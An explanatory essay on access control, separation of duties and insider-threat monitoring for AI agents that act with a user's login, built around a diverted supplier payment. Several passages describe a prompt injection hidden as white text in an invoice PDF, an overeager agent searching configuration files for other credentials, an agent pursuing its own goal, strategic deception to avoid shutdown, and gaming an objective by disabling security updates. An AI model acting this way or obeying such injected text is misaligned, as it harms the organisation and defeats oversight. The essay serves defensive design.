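# Access control and separation of duties for AI agents that act with a user's credentials

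## What valid credentials do and do not prove

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to send mail, run commands, edit files or make payments. To do this inside a company's systems, it needs access, and the quickest way to provide it is to let the agent use the login of the person it works for. The mail server, the code repository and the bank then treat the agent as an ordinary member of staff.

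Access control determines who may do what in a computer system. Separation of duties, an older idea from bookkeeping, divides permissions so that nobody can complete a sensitive task alone. Both developed around employees, as did the practice of watching for insiders, people with legitimate access who may misuse it through malice, error or someone else's manipulation. An agent using a clerk's login largely fits that description, though it is not a person. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, treats a compromised agent as an insider threat and warns that governance built for people does not always carry over to agents. How much carries over depends first on what a login proves.

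### Authentication, authorisation and audit

When someone pays an invoice through a finance system, the software does three separate jobs. Authentication establishes which account is acting. Authorisation determines whether that account may make the payment. Audit records the action so people can later work out who did what.

The digital identity *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as proving "possession and control" of something bound to an account, such as a password or a security key. A successful login therefore shows that whoever or whatever opened the session had the user's password and phone. The glossary defines a login as a session between a person and a system, but a program with the same secrets can often pass the same check. Some security keys require a button press, which NIST lists as a defence against malware that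 logs in without the user's knowledge. This helps at login, but an agent that takes over the browser ten minutes later inherits the open session without another button press.

A login reveals even less about why someone is acting. The glossary illustrates this with cross-site request forgery, an attack much older than AI agents. A customer has the bank's website open in one browser window and clicks a malicious link in an email, which authorises a large transfer. The account is the right one, the session is genuine and the customer is at the keyboard, but they never meant to send the money.

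Authorisation uses a list of permissions, each of which allows a principal a particular kind of access, such as reading a file but not changing it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations and "thus the unit of accountability". A principal can be a person, an agent or any other program. An audit log can identify only principals, so if a clerk and an agent share one account, the finance system records both their actions under the same name.

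### A clerk's agent with five permissions

Suppose that a finance clerk hands an agent the job of processing supplier invoices. The agent uses the clerk's login, which carries five permissions:

- create a supplier
- change a supplier's bank details
- enter an invoice
- approve a payment
- release a payment

Separation of duties is meant to keep one account from holding all of these. The example leaves them together for now because that makes the limits of a login easy to see.

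One morning the agent handles an invoice for €18,400 from Tarn Packaging, a long-standing supplier. The log contains four lines, all in the clerk's name:

1. 09:02:11, new bank details for Tarn Packaging
2. 09:02:14, new invoice, €18,400
3. 09:02:15, payment approved
4. 09:02:16, payment released

The money goes to an account that does not belong to Tarn Packaging. The finance system allowed each step because it found a valid session and a matching permission. If Tarn Packaging really had changed banks that week, correct handling of the invoice would have left the same four lines. Whether the payment is a loss depends on who owns the account, and that information is outside the finance system. With permission to create suppliers, the agent could also do this without Tarn Packaging, by setting up a new company, entering an invoice from it and paying it.

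The software recorded an approval in the third line, although only one account ever acted. As a control, an approval is a decision by a second principal that lets one specific action go ahead.

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a similar scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it without triggering an alert. The agent acts under its own identity, and the audit log looks legitimate. A log can therefore name the right agent without showing whose instructions it followed. The scenario is illustrative and doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

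### Impersonation and delegation

An agent can act for a user by impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, it uses the user's own login, and the records show only the user. Under delegation, it acts under its own identity with authority from a named user, and the records show both. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, makes this distinction for access tokens, the digital passes that programs present to services. An agent impersonating a user is "indistinguishable" from that user to any service that receives the token. Under delegation, the two identities stay separate, and a token can carry both names.

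Whether an agent acts in a user's name or its own is a separate question from how much it may do. Jones and colleagues note that impersonation can be limited in scope or time, or even to a single use. An agent might act in a clerk's name with a credential that is good for one payment, or in its own name with access to the entire ledger. A grant is the part of a user's authority that passes to an agent for a task, with its limits and expiry. An agent that has the clerk's password has no meaningful grant, because it can do whatever the clerk can do until somebody changes the password.

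NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, reports that people now routinely give agents their personal and work credentials. It also reports that agents on a user's own machine often run under the user's account, so they impersonate the user and have broad access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, found that services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it. The problem is worse with agents that click through web pages, because a website has almost no way to tell their actions from the user's.

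For payments, the company loses non-repudiation, the ability to show that a particular party authorised a transaction and cannot credibly deny it. After the Tarn Packaging payment, the clerk can say that the agent made it, and the company cannot tell from the log whether that is true. A dishonest clerk could make the payment by hand and blame the agent.

Delegation would correct the names in the log but leave open how much authority the agent should have. The usual answer is least privilege, a principle that also goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder, which gives a principal only the permissions its task needs. But a user typically gives an agent a goal and the agent picks the route. Zhou and Zhang's survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that different routes to one goal can touch different resources, and that permission for one need not cover another. "Pay Tarn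 Packaging" might mean paying the account on file or, if that payment fails, finding a new account number first. The invoice ends up paid either way, which illustrates Zhou and Zhang's point that finishing a task does not show that the agent stayed within its authority. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, asked for outside advice on how to apply least privilege to agents whose actions are unpredictable and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human authorisation.

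### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its authority even when its login and permissions are correct. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its name and describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which turns source code into an executable program, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. That directory also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

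The compiler had the right to touch that file, although the customer did not. Its authority came from both the customer who ran it and the operators who had licensed it, and it could not indicate which authority it was using for a given file. A program is a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate authority on their behalf, even though they lack that authority themselves. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and authorise writing to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the customer's own output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the debugging output.

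The clerk's agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds the clerk's authority over payments, and it reads mail from strangers who have none. Those strangers can misuse its authority through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads to redirect it from the user's task. Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, argues that language models may not be fixable. Engineers stopped attacks in which databases ran data as commands by making the database handle the two differently. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Developers can mark some of that text as data and train the model to respect the marking, but the model still has no built-in separation between data and commands. David C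 therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says designers can reduce the risk but should not expect to remove it.

One rule, from an online exchange between two developers, is that a model processing someone's material should drop to that person's privileges. In the payment example, Tarn Packaging is only entitled to submit an invoice, so an agent that has just read Tarn's PDF could enter the invoice but could not change bank details or release money. The drawback is that someone else must do those steps.

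### Four explanations for the same four lines

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The post describes a feature that lets Anthropic's coding agent work without asking its user about every command. Its examples come from software, but the reasons also apply to payments, and any of them could produce the log above.

The agent may have been overeager, meaning it took a step that helped with the task but that the user did not authorise. Say the clerk asked for the invoice to be paid today, and the payment to the account on file failed. The agent then found another account number in a two-year-old email and used it, but the number was out of date. Anthropic has seen similar behaviour in its own agents, one of which hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Such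 cases are hard to spot because the agent's reasoning is not hostile and looks like ordinary problem-solving.

The agent may instead have made an honest mistake, putting new bank details sent by a different supplier, Tarn Packing, on Tarn Packaging's record. In a similar example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

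In a prompt injection attack, an attacker can hide a line of white text on a white background in an invoice PDF, telling any AI system that reads it to update the bank details before paying. People fall for forged letters about new bank accounts too, but such a letter works only if the clerk believes something false, whereas the hidden line works if the agent simply treats it as part of the job.

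The remaining possibility is that the agent had a goal of its own and sent the money to an account it could draw on, for instance to rent computing capacity for a purpose nobody had given it. Around the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it tested every release for this behaviour and did not see it in practice, but that was one company's observation about its own models, several releases ago. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance states that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, such as misrepresenting their actions to avoid shutdown. It also describes a milder problem, in which an agent meets its objective as written but defeats its purpose, such as maximising a server's uptime by turning off security updates. Similarly, a payment agent scored on how many invoices it closes could learn to pay any account that the bank accepts.

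Blocking the payment would have prevented the loss in every case, as Anthropic argues for its own agents. The right response afterwards depends on the cause. The clerk can fix an overeager agent's instructions in a minute, but an agent with its own goals should not be handling payments at all. The four lines do not show which kind of agent the company has.

### How an agent differs from an employee

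A human clerk could also have left those four lines, through zeal, confusion, deception or greed. Controls for employees are therefore a sensible place to start, but five differences affect how well they transfer to AI agents.

- Agents are fast. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to shift an advertising budget, which could set off hundreds of separate operations within seconds. A clerk who notices an error after the third payment can stop. An agent may have finished the batch before anyone looks.
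- A company can run many copies of an agent, and some agents start others. Copies of one model are likely to share its weaknesses, so a hidden instruction that works on one invoice agent will probably work on the rest. Two clerks in different offices seldom make the same mistake in the same minute.
- An agent has no career to lose. Dismissal, prosecution and disgrace all weigh on a clerk who is tempted to steal, and it is not obvious what would take their place.
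- Agents are open to instructions in what they read. A clerk who found a line in an invoice ordering staff to change the bank details would be suspicious, or amused. An agent might comply.
- There is usually a written record of what the user asked an agent to do. This one favours the defender, since a manager's spoken request to a clerk often leaves no trace. Anthropic uses the record directly: an automated check compares the user's messages with the agent's proposed action, and treats whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The record can still be thin. South notes that an instruction may be no more than a scanned invoice and a voice command, and "sort out the Tarn invoice" leaves it open whether the clerk meant the bank details as well.

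## How duties are separated among people

The clerk in the Tarn Packaging example held all five payment permissions. If those permissions are divided among different people, a thief needs an accomplice, and a mistake goes through only if someone other than the person who made it also misses it.

*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, traces the first appearance of separation of duty in computer security to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, who called it separation of privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the British computer scientist Roger Needham with observing that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to open it.

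David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 paper on commercial security gave another reason to separate duties. A finance system can check that its records agree with one another, but it can't check them against what happens in the warehouse or at the supplier's bank. Clark and Wilson argued that a system can keep its records true to the outside world only indirectly, by having different people do different parts of the work. The steps in their purchasing example are ordering the goods, matching the invoice to the order, checking that the goods arrived, and authorising payment.

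### Choosing what to split

A company can design the split in four steps:

1. List every step of the task and the permission it needs.
2. Find the combinations that would let one person both do harm and hide it.
3. Give the parts of each combination to different people.
4. Check the result against the permissions people actually hold, and repeat the check whenever those change.

Concealment matters because most frauds of this kind have to go undetected for a while. Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) describes an executive director who had access to both his organisation's bank accounts and its accounting system. He wrote cheques to himself and changed the payee names in the accounts to those of regular vendors. He then altered the bank statements to match invoices he had made up, and filed them together. A court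 ordered him to repay $400,000. If he had only had access to the bank accounts, a bookkeeper could have found the cheques in his name.

Three combinations stand out among the five payment permissions:

- Someone who can create a supplier, enter an invoice, approve a payment and release it can pay a company that does not exist.
- Someone who can change bank details and release payments can send a genuine payment to the wrong account. The same person can restore the old account number the next day, so a colleague who opens the supplier's record sees nothing odd.
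- Someone who can enter an invoice and approve its payment can inflate a bill from a friendly supplier and share the difference.

The company can sometimes let one person do more than one step. For the purchasing example, Li and colleagues suggest requiring at least three people for the four steps, and never letting the person who orders goods also authorise payment for them. That person may still record the invoice.

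### The k-user rule

Static separation settles in advance who holds which permissions. Li and colleagues give it an exact form. Suppose that a task needs a set P of n permissions, and choose a number k between 2 and n. The rule is that no group of fewer than k users may together hold every permission in P. If A(u) stands for the permissions that user u holds, then for every choice of k − 1 users,

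A(u₁) ∪ A(u₂) ∪ … ∪ A(uₖ₋₁) must not contain all of P.

Groups smaller than k − 1 need no separate check, since taking people out of a group cannot add permissions to it. (Research on AI agents has picked up the same head count, for instance in Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*.)

Now suppose three people run the finance office. Ines is the clerk, Piotr keeps the supplier records and Ruth is the finance manager. The company sets k at 3, so no two of them together may hold all five permissions.

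| Permission | Normal arrangement | While Piotr is on leave |
|---|---|---|
| Create a supplier | Piotr | Piotr, Ines |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Piotr | Piotr, Ines |
| Enter an invoice | Ines | Ines |
| Approve a payment | Ruth | Ruth |
| Release a payment | Ines | Ines |

The normal arrangement satisfies the rule because no pair of people can perform all the duties. Ines and Piotr cannot approve a payment, Ines and Ruth cannot change the supplier records, and Piotr and Ruth can neither enter an invoice nor release money.

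Then Piotr goes away for two weeks, and Ines receives his permissions so she can cover for him. Ines and Ruth now hold all five between them, which violates the rule.

The leave arrangement would still pass with k set at 2, because Ines cannot approve payments. But she can steal a payment without an accomplice if the finance system looks up the account number at the moment of release. Ruth approves a genuine payment of €18,400 to Tarn Packaging, and Ines then changes the account number and releases the money. To catch this, the company needs a second rule that covers only changing bank details and releasing payments, and requires at least two people to do both. Li and colleagues' purchasing policy also pairs a broad rule with a narrow one.

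Fraud is possible even under the normal arrangement. Piotr could change Tarn Packaging's bank details to his own and wait for Ines to enter the next genuine invoice, Ruth to approve it, and Ines to release the payment. Neither Ines nor Ruth would know that anything was wrong. Three people would have taken part, as the rule requires, but Piotr would have needed only one permission to steal the money. The remedy is to split that permission as well, so that Piotr proposes a new account number and somebody else phones the supplier, on a number already on file, before the change takes effect. Requiring a certain number of people doesn't determine what each of them checks. Wang and Li studied richer rules that also set qualifications for the people involved. These help if the approver needs to be, say, an accountant, but a qualified approver can still fail to check.

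### Mutually exclusive roles

Large companies usually grant permissions through roles rather than to each person individually. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as "payables clerk", and then assigns people to those roles. Two roles are mutually exclusive if nobody may belong to both. A more general rule forbids anyone to belong to t or more roles in a given set of m.

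The finance office could define three roles: payables, with permission to enter invoices and release payments; supplier records, with permission to create suppliers and change bank details; and approver. If nobody may hold more than one role, using all five permissions always requires three people, even when staff join or leave. This rule would have prevented Ines from covering for Piotr.

Exclusion is meant to ensure that a task requires a minimum number of people, but the exclusion can hold even when fewer people could complete the task. Suppose an administrator adds both supplier permissions to the payables role so that clerks can correct typing errors. Everyone still has one role and the exclusion still holds, but any payables clerk and any approver now hold all five permissions between them. Li and colleagues warn that this is easy to miss because the US standard for role-based access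 control calls the exclusions themselves "separation of duty". A company can satisfy every constraint in the software without having recorded the constraints' purpose.

Checking the head count directly would be safer, but it takes much more computation as k grows. With k at 2, a program only has to check whether any one employee holds every permission. With larger k, it has to check groups of k − 1 people. Finding one group that holds every permission between them shows that the rule fails, but confirming the rule means ruling out every group. A company of 500 people contains 124,750 pairs, about 20.7 million groups of three and about 255 billion groups of five. Clever programming can skip many of these, but Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so there is no known method that is fast in every case.

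The proof uses a well-known hard problem called set covering, which is to decide whether some B sets in a collection together include every item on a list. The items represent permissions, each set represents one employee's permissions, and k equals B + 1. Any program that could quickly check the rule could then quickly solve the set covering problem.

Exclusions take much less computation to check, because the program only counts each person's roles. Someone still has to establish that the exclusions enforce the head count, and Li and colleagues show that this is coNP-complete as well. This holds even in the simplest case, where exclusions apply only to pairs of roles and the aim is to stop one person from holding everything. They also translate the question into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing programs solve well in practice. For Ines, Piotr and Ruth, a sheet of paper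 is enough, but the check becomes difficult in companies with hundreds of overlapping roles, where nobody can do it by eye.

### Separation by transaction

If Ines is ill, Ruth may have to enter an invoice. This is harmless if she doesn't approve the same invoice, but under static separation she can never hold both permissions. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, call static separation impractical because people in real organisations often have good reasons to act in two roles. Dynamic separation lets them hold both roles but restricts how they use them. Simon and Zurko collect several versions of it.

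- In the simplest, a person may belong to both roles but may not have both active at once. Li and colleagues object that Ruth could log in as a clerk, enter an invoice, log out, log in as an approver and approve it. They conclude that this version serves least privilege and does not separate duties at all.
- Object-based separation, which comes from Nash and Poland, stops anyone from acting twice on the same item. Ruth may enter the Tarn invoice and then has nothing more to do with it. This is secure but clumsy, since she can't go back to fix a typing error.
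- Operational separation lets a person hold several roles as long as those roles don't add up to a complete business task. It rules out some harmless arrangements, such as letting Ruth do every step of the job on different invoices.
- History-based separation combines the last two. A person may have permission for every step but may not carry out every step on the same item. The rule can also fix an order, for example that a purchase must exist before anyone approves it, or ask for two approvals in either order.

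History-based rules need a record of who did what that the software can check before allowing the next step. A paper voucher carries this record in its signatures. Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed giving database records the same property, and Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, applied the idea to issuing a cheque. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. The record first lists the role required for each step, and a person's name replaces the role when they complete that step. If Tom prepares the voucher and Dick approves it, the system blocks Tom from issuing the cheque because his name is already on the record. Harry, another clerk, can issue it, and Tom can still issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared.

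This does not work for records that last for years. An account may have hundreds of debits and credits, and the company has only a few dozen clerks, so it cannot require a different person for each one. Sandhu proposes keeping the full history on short-lived records such as vouchers, and letting account balances change only through a voucher. The account keeps a short history, including who opened it, so the system can stop Dick from approving cheques for an account he created. A similar rule in the finance office would stop whoever last changed Tarn Packaging's bank details from releasing money to it. Ines could then cover for Piotr without being able to redirect a payment alone.

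Under dual control, two people take part in the same step, as when two bank officials sign a large cashier's cheque. It suits actions that are hard to undo and don't divide naturally into parts, such as releasing a very large payment. Sandhu's scheme allows for it by letting a step go ahead once it has enough votes. The weakness of dual control is that both people usually look at the same screen. If the account number on the screen is wrong, the second signature adds little unless the second person checks the number against another source. People who sign all day also tend to stop checking.

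### What NIST and Carnegie Mellon ask for

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers separation of duties in control AC-5. Each organisation must decide and document which of its duties need separating, then define access permissions that support the separation. The accompanying discussion includes one split that makes sense almost everywhere: the people who administer access control should not also administer the audit function. Otherwise an administrator could grant a permission, use it and then alter the log to hide what they did.

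Gardner and colleagues recommend separation of duties for all staff in all business processes. They want software to enforce it where possible, because employees can easily get around one that exists only as a written policy. Their examples include online authorisation by a manager for critical data entry, independent review and testing of code by people other than its developer, and separate people for making and restoring backups. They also ask organisations to review everyone's permissions at least once a year and whenever someone changes jobs, because companies readily grant the access a new job requires but forget to remove the old access.

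Separating system administration duties takes at least two administrators, and a small organisation that can afford only one should recognise that it is running a greater risk. It can still separate auditing from administration by giving the logs to a non-technical manager, an independent reviewer or an investigator, as long as the administrator has no control over the auditing. An earlier edition, the CERT Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Fifth Edition* (2016), recommends only to large organisations that they review all sensitive positions for people who can perform critical functions without oversight. It recommends that organisations of every size audit permissions and give administrators a second, ordinary account for everyday work. In a three-person finance office, an owner who receives the bank statements straight from the bank might serve the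 same purpose as an independent log reader. The statements are less useful if they pass through the finance office first, as the executive director's case showed.

It is hard to say how much fraud these controls prevent. Gardner and colleagues write that employees are less likely to do something malicious if they need a colleague's help, which is plausible. But their collection of more than 3,000 incidents contains only cases in which a court convicted someone or found them liable, so it leaves out any employee who considered a theft and gave up because it needed two people.

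### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank that collapsed in February 1995, is the standard example of what happens when duties are not separated. Nick Leeson traded futures for its Singapore subsidiary and also ran the settlement office there, which confirmed trades, recorded them and arranged payment.

A settlement office normally checks traders' descriptions of their deals against information it receives from the exchange. In Singapore, the settlement staff worked for Leeson. He moved losing trades into account 88888, nominally an error account for holding small mistakes until someone corrected them, and kept it out of most of the reports that went to London. As the losses grew, the exchange demanded larger deposits, and Leeson asked head office for the money.

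A 1994 internal audit at Barings found that one man was in charge of both dealing and settlement and recommended a change, but he still effectively controlled both when the bank failed. The losses came to £827 million, more than Barings could cover, and the Dutch bank ING bought it for £1.

Leeson lost the money as a trader and was able to hide the loss because he also controlled settlement. A trader without that control can also lose a great deal, but usually can't hide it for two and a half years. The dual role was not the only failure. Barings' head office in London sent hundreds of millions of pounds to Singapore without establishing what the money was for, and a proper reconciliation there could have exposed the account even with Leeson in both jobs. Barings had also carried out the fourth step of the design procedure in its audit, which identified the dual role as a problem, but the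 bank left it in place.

### Collusion

Separation of duties means that a fraud needs more people, but sometimes enough people are willing to take part. Gardner and colleagues describe a clerk at a department of motor vehicles who worked with three accomplices for more than five years. They issued over 1,000 fraudulent driving licences at $800 to $1,600 each. Applicants paid one insider in the car park, then went inside to be processed by another. It took surveillance of the office to catch the group.

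Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs each operation, so that conspirators can't count on handling the same transaction. If a company has ten approvers and a dishonest clerk has recruited one of them, a false invoice has a one in ten chance of reaching the accomplice, and otherwise goes to an honest approver. The chance that five in a row reach the accomplice is one in 100,000. Both chances are higher if the company has fewer approvers.

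A commercial security device that Nash and Poland studied used a milder form of the same idea. As Simon and Zurko recount, the system had two groups of authorising officers. Every day a manager picked one or two officers from each group, and each transaction needed authorisation from both groups. In its catalogue, NIST also suggests rotating the people who give dual authorisation. Many banks require staff in sensitive posts to take two consecutive weeks of leave, because a fraud that needs daily attention tends to surface when someone else does the job.

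### Emergency access

Separating duties delays work when the right person is absent. Sandhu thought that a supervisor should be able to step into a clerk's role without calling an administrator, but should still be unable to approve a voucher that he prepared himself. If he prepares one while the clerks are at lunch and no other supervisor is around, nobody can approve it. Sandhu would let a returning clerk take over responsibility for the preparation, which replaces the supervisor's name with the clerk's and leaves the data unchanged. The supervisor can then approve the voucher. This saves retyping, but if the clerk doesn't read the voucher, no second person has checked it.

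Swapping permissions for a few days can let one person complete a transaction that should require two. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob has permission to order goods and places an order. His employer then replaces that permission with permission to authorise payments, and Bob authorises payment for his own order. A static check doesn't detect this because he never held both permissions at once. The employer can prevent it by clearing all open orders before the swap or by keeping a history of each order.

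For emergencies, many organisations keep a "break-glass" account with wide access, whose credentials stay locked away. Using it sets off an alert, the access expires after a short time, and someone else reviews what the user did. For those few hours, the organisation relies on detecting misuse instead of preventing it, so its protection depends on the quality of the review. In its catalogue, NIST also tells organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation where safety depends on an immediate response. For example, an operator who needs to shut down an overheating reactor should not have to find a second person to approve it.

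### Cost, and what to do when software decides

Separating duties can require extra people, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that organisations can find the payroll hard to justify. It can also delay work. Sandhu warned that if controls don't allow for lunch breaks and holidays, users will look for ways around them to get their work done. A common compromise is to require one approver for a small payment and two for a large one. People may then split a large invoice into several small ones, so the limit should apply to a supplier's total over some period as well as to each payment.

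Another way to save money is to have software approve vouchers, for example by checking that the vendor delivered what the purchase order called for. Some argued in the 1980s that once a program makes the decisions, there is no reason to separate preparation, approval and issue. One program could do all three, as long as its programmer was not the person who used it. Sandhu disagreed. He wanted three separate programs and a rule that no single programmer could modify all of them. Duties would then be separated among the people who write and install the code, rather than among the people who process vouchers.

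A case in the Carnegie Mellon guide supports him. An investment trader had a degree in computer science, and his employer gave him access to the source code of its trading system. He added a back door to the code and used it to hide nearly $700 million in losses over several years.

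## How insider-threat monitoring works for people

Piotr's job requires the permission that would let him redirect Tarn Packaging's payment, so access control won't stop him. But he might do it at ten at night, or for a supplier that hasn't been in touch for a year. Insider-threat monitoring tries to detect signs like these, usually by scoring what each employee does and investigating the highest scores.

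Insider-threat monitoring detects misuse in two basic ways. In signature detection, someone describes the bad behaviour in advance, such as one person changing an account number and then releasing money to it. Anomaly detection treats any behaviour that is unusual for the person doing it as suspect. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) notes that anomaly detection can find misuse that nobody wrote a rule for, but that an attacker can teach the system to accept the misuse as normal. Most monitoring programmes combine the two methods.

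### From logs to a score

Monitoring starts with collecting records. Gardner and colleagues list 40 possible sources, of which 25 are technical, such as email, file access and printer logs. The other 15 include door-badge records, travel reports and disciplinary files. Few organisations have the resources to use them all, so the guide recommends starting with the most valuable assets and the ways someone could damage them. For the finance office, that probably means supplier records, payments and email.

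The records go into a security information and event management system (SIEM), which lets analysts search them together. In one of the guide's cases, an employee disabled her antivirus software, used malware to get into her supervisor's computer, and planted destructive code on a critical server. Each step could have set off an alert, but her employer treated the steps as isolated events and responded to none.

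Next, the software has to work out which records belong to the same person. Ines might be a name in the email system, a staff number in the finance system and a badge number at the door. Once the software has linked these, it can spot contradictions. If Ines's account is active at her desk while the badge records show that she has left the building, somebody else may be using it. Shared accounts undermine this step, and a clerk's account becomes shared when she gives an agent her login.

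The software then turns events into numbers for each person and period, often a day. It might count logins outside office hours, files copied and emails sent to outside addresses. Most of these numbers are usually zero. Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, point out that a model trained to reproduce normal behaviour can score well just by reproducing the zeros. They trained their model on two separate inputs, whether an activity occurred and how much of it there was. Short attacks showed up mainly as activity where there was usually none, while the amount of activity also helped reveal longer ones. The length of the period also matters, because a short period gives little context and a long one mixes a brief attack with more normal activity.

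#### Comparing people with their past and their peers

Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, use a common way to measure a departure from someone's own habits:

score = |x − μ| / σ

Here x is the latest count, μ is the person's running average and σ is how much the count usually varies. After each period, the new average is 8% of the latest count plus 92% of the old average. Suppose Piotr changes bank details for two suppliers on an average day, with a σ of 1. If he changes seven today, his score is 5, and his average rises only to 2.4. But if he increases the number slowly over several months, his average will rise too.

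Theft can go unnoticed when it follows a steady routine. Gardner and colleagues describe a financial analyst who came into the office every Sunday for two years, copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a flash drive each time, and sold more than two million records in total. By the second year, a Sunday download was normal for him. His employer had noticed the odd hours but thought he was hardworking.

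The analyst would have stood out against colleagues in the same job, unless they also copied records on Sundays. Peer comparison catches activity that a personal baseline has come to include as normal, but it requires colleagues who do similar work. Piotr is the only person in his office who keeps supplier records, so the software has nobody to compare him with. The software also needs a history of suitable length. Gardner and colleagues warn that a short history can make a seasonal peak look normal, while a long one is more likely to include undiscovered misuse.

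#### Combining evidence

Kausar and colleagues add up five weighted scores, covering a person's own baseline, a separate anomaly test, peers, email and a guess at the person's goal. To confirm an alert, the system requires a high total and at least two different kinds of evidence with a minimum combined weight. A late login alone would not be enough, but one followed by a bulk download might be.

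This evidence gate removes many false alarms but misses anyone who does harm in one step. It would miss Piotr's change to Tarn Packaging's account number, which is a single event of a kind he performs every day. Flynt (2026) found the same problem in *OrgForge-IT*, where a simulated employee published a password in some code and did nothing else wrong. A rule that required two signals could not catch him, so Flynt added a separate scan for events that are serious on their own.

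The threshold in Kausar and colleagues' system also depends on trust. Everyone starts with a trust score of 0.70. An alert that turns out to be right lowers the score by 0.18, and one that turns out to be wrong raises it by 0.05, up to a limit of 0.95. A higher score raises the threshold, which means fewer alerts for people whose jobs involve a lot of odd but harmless activity. But it also means that an insider who talks his way out of an alert is harder to flag the next time.

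#### Investigating within a budget

An analyst must then read the alerts. An analyst with two hours a day who spends 20 minutes on each alert can read six, however many the software produces. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the fixed threshold with a ranking by risk, and the analyst works down the list until time runs out. An alert ranks higher if it is severe or rare, if it doesn't recur on a regular schedule, or if many other alerts, especially of different types, occur around the same time on the same machine or account.

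Across eight datasets, a true alert ranked above a false one about 92% of the time, compared with 72% when ranking by severity alone and 50% by chance. The alerts were about cyberattacks in general and came mostly from test networks, so the figures may not hold for insiders. A good ranking also doesn't guarantee that the top six alerts include a true one, because that depends heavily on how many true alerts there are.

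### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, 5 of whom are malicious, and its detector flags 95% of malicious employees and 1% of innocent ones. It will flag about 5 malicious employees (0.95 × 5 = 4.75) and about 40 innocent ones (0.01 × 3,995 = 39.95), so only about 11% of its alerts will be right.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. The base rate, the share of employees who are malicious, is 5/4,000, or 0.00125. The probability that a flagged employee is malicious is

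(0.00125 × 0.95) / (0.00125 × 0.95 + 0.99875 × 0.01) ≈ 0.11

The second term in the denominator dominates because so many people are innocent. Even if a detector caught all five malicious employees, only 11% of its alerts would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 54%.

Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusions, using a small site that produced a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives a base rate of 1 in 50,000 records. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about the alarm at that rate. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of people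 running power stations and paper mills suggested that operators lose faith in an alarm even when half of its warnings are real.

The period over which the false-alert rate is measured also matters. If the detector flags 1% of innocent employees every day, the company gets about 40 false alerts a day, or 10,000 in a working year of 250 days. If the days were independent, an honest employee would have a 92% chance of being flagged at least once in that year.

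Even when only 11% of alerts are right, a flagged employee is about 85 times as likely to be malicious as a colleague picked at random. That justifies spending 20 minutes checking, but not suspending the employee.

### The CERT test data

Companies rarely publish logs of their staff's activity, and they don't know how many insiders they failed to catch. Researchers therefore rely heavily on datasets from Carnegie Mellon's CERT Division, which contain simulated records of logins, email, web browsing, file access and removable device use at an imaginary company. In release 4.2, 70 of the 1,000 users are malicious. In release 6.2, 5 of the 4,000 users are, as in the example above.

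The data is synthetic, so Kausar and colleagues are wrong to call it "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset". Beadles and Cain, citing a paper on the data by Glasser and Lindauer, say it is useful for checking whether a method can find well-defined anomalies, but that results on it don't directly indicate how well the method would perform in a working company.

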